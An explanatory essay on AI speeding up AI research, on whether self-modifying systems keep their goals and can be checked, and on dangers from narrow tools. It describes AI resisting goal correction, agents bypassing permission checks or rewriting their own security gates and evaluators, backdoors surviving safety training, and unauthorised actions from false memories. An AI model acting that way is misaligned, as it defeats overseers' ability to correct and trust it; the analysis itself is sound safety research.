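Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

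The test is useful for comparing models because the starting code and the checks stay the same. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train Claude 52 times as fast. It depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and a company's real training software probably has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for instance, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor for this task is how well the weak model does by itself. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The agents' score was the share of the gap that they closed:

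share of gap closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings.

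The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a definite score to raise.

A more serious weakness is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The dispute over computing power also depends on whether the improvements agents find carry over to larger models. If most don't, a company will still need many large, expensive experiments, however many small ones its agents can run.

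Skill at choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

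Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% here doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of those. A model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than about two-thirds of their decisions.

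Using Claude to judge Claude may also favour the models. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. But with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's staff could write far more code and run far more experiments without producing better models any sooner. METR has tried to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do so while preparing to sell shares to the public.

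The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, until 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed employees in about fifteen sessions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from an AI news site, reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

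The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
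| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Changing those assumptions gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in about four months as it used to make in a year.

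METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

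If METR's central guesses are right, AI's contribution is large but much smaller than people think. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

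Both figures could be true because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 55% unchanged, the whole process would take 0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 12, or about 0.59, of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

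Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which someone would need to judge whether the feedback loop is close to sustaining itself. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify that finding without the redacted evidence.

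There is some reason to trust it because METR kept control of its conclusions and openly criticised the redactions, even though it acknowledged that doing so could lose it future access to companies. But its overall estimate of about 2 is an informed judgement by people who saw more than they could publish, and not all of them agreed with it. Whether a pace of this order crosses a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy is a separate dispute, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already does.

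### Research questions without a score

Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without one. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

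For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit for AI chips, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

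The agents did very well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed people to fix only one software bug. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to the authors'. But the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests and then stayed with poor ones. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

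Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents then added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. AI may be better at recognising weak research than producing good research, and developers could use that skill to train better research agents. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

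Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already worked out their own answers, knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw almost all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But both models predate GPT-6 Astra, and the study can't show how later models would do.

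AI-written papers have sometimes done better with ordinary reviewers. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Conference reviewing is erratic, which weakens this evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

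### Do the gains stop at checkable tasks?

Salvaggio attributes this contrast between engineering and research to a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the patterns that led to correct answers more likely. The method only works on problems whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but argues they don't show progress in the other abilities AI would need to improve itself, such as finding a new direction when the current one fails.

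This criticism is fair for most of the evidence. The training-code test and the supervision experiment both had automatic scores, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The agents failed in the only study without a score.

OpenAI's latest figures support Salvaggio only in part. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from the company's November update that agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training. Programmers can usually test whether such code works, so a checkable answer evidently doesn't guarantee success when the task is difficult.

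Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making a model larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this work. Even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, Anthropic expects progress to speed up, because each person can direct far more work than before.

The disagreement is about how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving known scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know, and nobody has published a good estimate. METR's assessment suggests that improving known scores is a large enough part to matter, since models have probably improved faster even though agents still choose research directions badly. The acceleration won't necessarily sustain itself, because open-ended judgement could still become the bottleneck.

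### What people still do

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no minimum success rate. Two months later, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

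The two companies describe the remaining human work in similar ways. People still:

- set research priorities and choose which problems are worth solving;
- judge which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end;
- write the scoring rules for the problems they give to agents;
- review much of the code that AI writes;
- decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Claude now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test found that its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

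In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading work is a bigger role than writing its code, but the figure comes from the company's own account of how it divides the work.

### Sudden or gradual?

If AI had suddenly taken over AI research, the various measures should have risen together. They are in fact at very different stages.

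| Measure | Latest figure | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Yes |
| Agents' share of total working time in OpenAI's research department | About 76% (August 2026) | Yes, since June 2026 |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone | 46% (November 2026) | Not quite |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | 26% (September 2026) | No |
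| Papers on open-ended questions that the experts accepted | 0 of 2 (August 2026) | No |

A rule that applied once AI did "most" of the work of AI development would already cover both companies if "most" meant most of the code or hours, but not if it meant leading the research.

The individual measures have mostly risen gradually, though the pace has sometimes changed. For example, the amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer.

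The capability scores are harder to interpret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule out this reading because, with them included, the scores show a lasting rise in the rate of progress. According to Brinsa, METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. On the evidence so far, AI's share of the work has grown steadily, with no single moment at which AI took over, and the pace of improvement has probably picked up since late 2025.

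People outside a company see its progress only when it releases a model, so they may mistake a steady rise for a sudden jump. By then, the company's own researchers have already started using the new model to build the next one.

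## What self-modification does to safety testing and goals

The other main argument for treating self-rewriting AI separately would hold even if progress were slow. A safety test examines one version of a system, so if the system then changes itself, people rely on a version nobody tested. Yudkowsky had this problem in mind in 2001 when he warned about safeguards that work for a while and then fail. The problem would matter less if good goals reliably survived every change, or if some check could stop every bad change before it took effect.

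### Would a system protect its goals?

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a well-known argument that goals would survive:

1. A goal-directed system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a better learning method, for example, helps it permanently.
3. A change that altered the goal would make the system work for something else from then on.
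4. Judged by the present goal, that is a terrible outcome, so the system will avoid such changes and protect its goal from interference.

A system that valued books, for instance, would avoid any change that might lead it to burn them. In a later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He allows a few exceptions. A system might accept a new goal if the alternative was destruction, or adopt a visible desire for revenge to deter attackers.

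The robot has a very narrow goal, but it needs broad abilities to behave as the argument describes. It has to understand its own workings, predict what a change to them would do, and realise that people may interfere. Stockfish plays chess extremely well but can do none of these things. The argument therefore applies only to systems with broad abilities, and having a narrow goal does not exempt them.

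Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it needs two conditions. Their agents choose actions by a rule of this form:

value of an action = expected utility now + γ × value of what follows

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result depends on which goal the agent uses to score the future, and on whether it takes into account that its modified self will choose the later actions.

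| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later choices to come from | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or modified self | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified self | It makes only changes that do no harm by its present goal |

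Suppose a chess agent finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. The realistic agent predicts that using the bug would make its future self play badly, which is a worse outcome under its current goal, so it doesn't use it.

Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted, and the proof assumes that it chooses perfectly and knows what each modification will do. Real systems are far from meeting these assumptions. A language model doesn't store its goal in a separate file that it could copy into the next version, and nobody can fully predict how a training run will change its behaviour. A capable system might try to keep its goals and still lose them through a change it misunderstood.

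Preserving the original goal would not necessarily be good either. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the goal wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to keep learning what people value, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Goal preservation would keep an accurate safety test valid for longer, but it would also preserve any flaws the test had missed.

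### Can a system trust its successor?

To keep its goals, a system would need some way to check a proposed successor. It would need a general reason to trust the successor, because a successor whose every action it could predict would hardly be cleverer than the system itself.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013, using imaginary agents that act only when they have proved an action safe. A parent agent is considering whether to build a child that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The parent can verify that the child will act only on a proof of safety. But to conclude that the child's actions will be safe, the parent also has to believe that whatever the child proves is true. Since they share a proof system, the parent has to believe this about its own proofs too.

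Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It shows that if a proof system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Mathematicians have standard methods for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that L is provable. Putting the two together, it can prove P.
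3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
4. Now add self-trust: "if P is provable, then P is true". Together with step 3, this gives "if L is provable, then P is true".
5. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L. By step 2, it can prove P.

These steps work for any statement P. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs of safety would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can trust itself only when "it already knows the answer". Weaver (2013) observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the same difficulty affects a machine considering a rewrite of its own code.

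A system can prove that a weaker one is sound, but if each system built a weaker successor, reasoning power would eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this but have strange side effects. In one, the agents conclude that standard set theory is inconsistent. Weaver's suggested solutions include limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offered two that don't.

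The theorem is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because it concerns certainty by proof. Present-day systems choose their modifications by testing, which never gave certainty. Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities look strong enough. He also says the whole field is a long way from offering practical advice. It is still true that a system is poorly placed to verify itself, though an outside checker with stronger axioms can sometimes verify it.

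### A gate for every change

Developers could instead add a gate that accepts or rejects each change the system proposes. No such gate is perfect, and the chance that it misses something grows with the number of unsafe proposals. If a gate passes 1% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 unsafe proposals is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 unsafe proposals, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

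The gate can keep the total risk down by becoming stricter. Suppose it passes the nth unsafe proposal with probability 0.01/n². The total can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, however many proposals there are:

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

So the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change stays below 1.7%. But a gate that rejected everything would do even better, and the system would never improve. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore asks whether a gate can meet two conditions at once. Let eₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Then:

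- e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … must be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … must be infinite, so that useful changes never run out.

The theorem says that a large class of gates can't meet both. These gates work like a spam filter. They measure some features of a proposed change and classify it as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike, rejecting more of the unsafe ones means rejecting more of the safe ones too:

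aₙ ≤ C × eₙ^β

The constant C and the exponent β, which is between 0 and 1, depend on how much the two groups overlap. If eₙ falls as 1/n², aₙ must fall at least as fast as 1/n^(2β). The acceptances aₙ then have a finite sum whenever β is above one half, which the theorem's conditions allow.

The cost can be severe. In one of Scrivens's examples, the gate measures a single score that follows a bell curve for each group, and the averages of the two groups are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate with the error rates above would do this:

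| Proposal | Chance of accepting it if unsafe | Chance of accepting it if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10th | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal in an endless series were safe, this gate would on average accept fewer than one of them.

The theorem rests on assumptions that don't hold everywhere:

- **Overlap.** No set of features that the gate would accept can belong only to safe changes. If the two groups are completely separate, a perfect gate is possible.
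- **Lasting overlap.** The overlap stays the same, or at least never shrinks towards nothing, as proposals accumulate. The theorem still covers a gate that learns from earlier proposals, because learning can alter which changes the gate accepts but not how alike the two groups look.
- **Continuous changes.** The system adjusts numbers such as weights. The result may not apply to a limited set of discrete options, so it doesn't transfer directly to an agent that edits the text of its scaffold.
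- **Errors that fall fast enough.** The proof covers error rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p, with p above 1. For some slower schedules whose total is still finite, the best classifier may meet both conditions.

For the slower schedules, Scrivens shows separately that, in the same bell-curve example, a gate that passes one in a million unsafe proposals can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. He also acknowledges that an ordinary classifier may be good enough for 100 or fewer changes if the developer tolerates some risk. The limit therefore matters most for a system that changes its weights automatically and very often.

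### Proofs, or more evidence

Scrivens's own way round the theorem is to accept only changes that someone can prove safe. Start with a version that is known to be safe by some margin m, such as a robot controller whose closest approach to any obstacle is m. Let L be the most that its path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts any new version within a distance r of the original, where:

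r = m ÷ L

The path then shifts by less than L × r = m, so the robot hits nothing. The gate never accepts an unsafe change and still accepts some useful ones. The theorem doesn't apply here because no version within distance r is unsafe, so the two groups don't overlap there.

But the guarantee is narrow. All accepted versions lie within a fixed distance of the first one, so even an endless series of acceptances may add up to little improvement. To go further, someone has to establish that a new starting point is safe and measure its margin. Scrivens calculates that only about two training steps fit within the proven distance for a model with about 7 billion weights.

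The guarantee also covers only the property in the proof. Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2 and counted a changed model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. All 50 of the changed models inside the boundary met that standard. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot will deceive its users. Scrivens also estimated L by sampling, so the test was not a proof.

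Developers can also collect more evidence as they go. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh examples, and a fixed error budget covers the whole series of tests. With a total budget of 5%, the kth test gets:

αₖ = 0.05 ÷ [k(k + 1)]

These allowances add up to 5%, which is the maximum chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the chosen score. Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, about 8,100 comparisons are enough for a change that raises the score by five percentage points to have an 80% chance of acceptance in the first test, and about 18,200 are enough in the hundredth. Halving the improvement quadruples both numbers.

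This doesn't contradict Scrivens, whose theorem assumes that good and bad changes continue to look alike. Testing each change on more examples makes them easier to tell apart, so the impossibility depends partly on how much testing is done. A simulation shows why the extra testing is worthwhile. When a system adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it accepted at least one that brought no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each 40 rounds long.

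The method still needs a score that captures safety, and a change can improve the average score while making a rare disaster more likely. The guarantee also fails if the system can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. Wu and colleagues require that the system be unable to alter any of these.

### Flaws that outlast their source

A single bad change does more damage if later versions inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways this could happen. It describes two hypothetical coding agents that discover the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing its task and uses the skill again. A later model then trains on the results and inherits the mistake.

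Selection can make this worse. Suppose a system proposes two changes, one that would lead to harmful actions in 10% of cases and another that would do so in 30%. Picking at random gives an average risk of 20%. If the riskier change is always selected because it finishes more tasks, the risk is 30%, even though the proposals are the same.

Both examples are hypothetical. The survey cites many real experiments, but most of them examine one link in the chain.

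| Flaw | What experiments have found | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Backdoors that researchers had trained into models survived later safety training | That similar behaviour arises unprompted and lasts through many rounds |
| Inherited traits | A model passed on a trait through training data that didn't openly express it | That traits build up along a line of self-made successors |
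| Weaker safeguards | Further training weakened safety behaviour, even when the new data seemed harmless | How much protection survives a long series of different updates |
| False memories | Agents with false memories of having permission took unauthorised actions | That ordinary self-improvement often creates such memories |

Gong and colleagues say that such studies don't necessarily show that risk accumulates under recursive self-improvement, and that finding the same failure in several descendants doesn't prove they inherited it, since the same cause may have produced it separately in each. They recommend removing the original source of a flaw, keeping the changed system, and testing whether the flaw remains.

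In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small language model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, with monitoring software that could stop the process. Their index of drift, which combines changes in meaning, wording, format and statistical patterns, rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds. The model broke none of their rules for programming and mathematics, but it broke rules 170 times on the 63 truthfulness tasks. More than half of these violations were fabrications.

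This fits the pattern that rules are easier to maintain when a program can check them. But the model revised only its answers, not its weights, so the experiment can't show what a line of successors would inherit. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a test of one version's ability can be a poor guide to the ability of its descendants. Nobody has shown that the same is true of safety tests, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more reliable.

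### Human-made updates also invalidate tests

A good objection is that people constantly update software too, and their updates also make old safety tests out of date. A developer that trains a new version of a chatbot has to repeat the tests, whoever wrote the training code. In several of the experiments in the survey, researchers changed the model, with no self-modification.

Gradual decline through approved updates is not a new problem either. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on "bio-creep" in medical prediction models. If each new version only has to be about as good as the last, every update can pass while the model slowly gets worse. If each update is allowed to lower performance by one percentage point, ten updates could lower it by ten. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the decline, whether people or an AI made the changes.

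On this view, self-modification differs from ordinary updating only in how often the system changes, how well people understand the changes, and who approves them. Frequency matters. A safety check that misses 1% of unsafe changes has a 96% chance of stopping all of them if there are four in a year. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of self-modification in about two weeks. If every round produced an unsafe change, the same check would have a 45% chance of stopping them all. But this is a difference of degree, and companies whose engineers use AI to write most of their code are already moving in the same direction.

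Updates made by people aren't clearly easier to understand than those an AI agent makes to itself. An engineer can read an agent's edit to its scaffold because it is code, but nobody can read the billions of weights changed by a training run, even one planned entirely by people. How easily people can understand a change depends more on whether it affects the scaffold or the weights than on who makes it. Readable edits lose this advantage if the agent makes them faster than anyone can review them.

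The reply is weakest on approval. A company's engineers can approve a bad update or relax a test, but the model they are testing normally takes no part in the decision. A self-modifying system may be able to change the test. Gong and colleagues compare an agent that saves one unsafe skill with an agent that rewrites its procedure for admitting skills to skip the security check. The second change affects every later update. Tests designed for the old procedure may also miss the kinds of changes the new one produces.

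The obvious remedy is to keep the test out of the system's reach, and Gong and colleagues recommend that whatever proposes a lasting change should not be able to approve it. Some proposals also require a person to approve certain changes. But a second AI model used as a checker may miss the same problems as the first. Omohundro also argued that a sufficiently capable system would try to get around any barrier to self-improvement, perhaps by building another agent to do what it was not allowed to do itself. His prediction concerns very capable goal-directed systems, so it gives little reason to doubt that file permissions can restrain a simple program.

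The reply therefore refutes the broad claim that self-modification makes safety tests worthless, but not the narrower claim that tests lose most of their value when a system can alter them, alter the rule for passing them, or change faster than its developers can repeat them. The distinction between narrow and general AI doesn't show which systems meet these conditions. A narrow program-search system that can edit its own scoring function meets at least one, while a general coding agent that can rewrite its tools but not its tests may meet none, if its developers test each new version before they rely on it.

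## Dangers from systems that are narrow or do not modify themselves

Narrow systems and general systems that don't modify themselves have both already produced serious dangers, and one of them led to an attack on a real company. Both groups should be fairly safe if the common claim draws a useful line.

### A drug-discovery program turned round

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it to give a talk on how such software could be misused, which its researchers had never considered. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how they prepared. Their program normally penalised toxicity, and they made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent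 and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of these molecules, and some of the program's predictions that they were toxic may be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program, and that this is worrying whether or not these molecules would work. To use one as a weapon, someone would also have to make and deliver it. The researchers were nevertheless concerned that few rules stop commercial laboratories from making new toxic chemicals to order.

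The program was very narrow and didn't change itself. The danger came from its skill at a single task and from the people who chose its goal. It had been harmless only because of a setting that anyone with access to the software could reverse.

### Biological design tools

Similar AI tools now exist for proteins, genes and viruses. RAND Europe, a research institute, counted 1,131 of them from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look case by case). Several Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

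These ratings are judgements about possible misuse, not records of actual harm. They cover only advanced tools, so they don't imply that a quarter of all 1,131 are dangerous. But the tools rated as dangerous are hard to control. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the tools in the highest-risk group, or at least eight of the 13, are open source. Nobody can recall a tool once it has been released this way. Many of the tools also need only modest computing power, so a regulator who watched only the largest AI models would miss them.

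GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* contrasts biological tools with chatbots. The usual worry about a chatbot is that it gives an unskilled person some of an expert's knowledge. Some biological tools could instead advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. On this account, a narrow tool may make the worst possible attack more severe than a general one would.

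General AI is starting to make these tools easier to use. This weakens a possible defence of the common claim, that few people can pick the right tool, prepare its inputs, interpret its results and combine it with others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, cites a RAND study in which AI agents could already do some of the work of selecting and operating biological tools. The brief warns that agents and tools together may create risks that neither creates to the same degree alone.

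The brief calls its findings preliminary, and much of it concerns what agents may be able to do in future. It also describes safeguards at the physical stage, including upgraded screening of DNA orders, which can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has disguised. Even so, the danger it describes fits poorly into the distinction between narrow and general AI. A general agent does the planning, a narrow tool provides the specialist ability, and neither has to modify itself, so an inspector who assessed them separately could pass both.

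### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Narrow software can also do expensive damage without anyone intending harm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the American stockbroker Knight Capital caused a flood of unintended share orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

This was ordinary automated trading software that could not learn and could do nothing except handle orders. Greater intelligence would not have made the accident worse. The software traded without a person approving each order, and faster than the staff could find the fault. The loss threatened the firm's survival, but it fell mainly on Knight and its investors and stopped growing once the software stopped trading.

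### Ten thousand software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model from the tests of research skill, is a general system whose weights do not change while it works. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

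Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and here it published a check on the results. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those by late May:

- 1,587, or 90.6%, were real flaws.
- 1,094, or 62.4%, were both real and as serious as high or critical.

If the same share holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws (0.624 × 6,202). The model overrates severity fairly often, but the total is still very large. The same correction may not apply to the partners' ten thousand, because they were checking their own software.

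Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The same cybersecurity skills help attackers and defenders, so the danger depends on who can use them and how quickly others respond. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Withholding it could only help temporarily. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached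 the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

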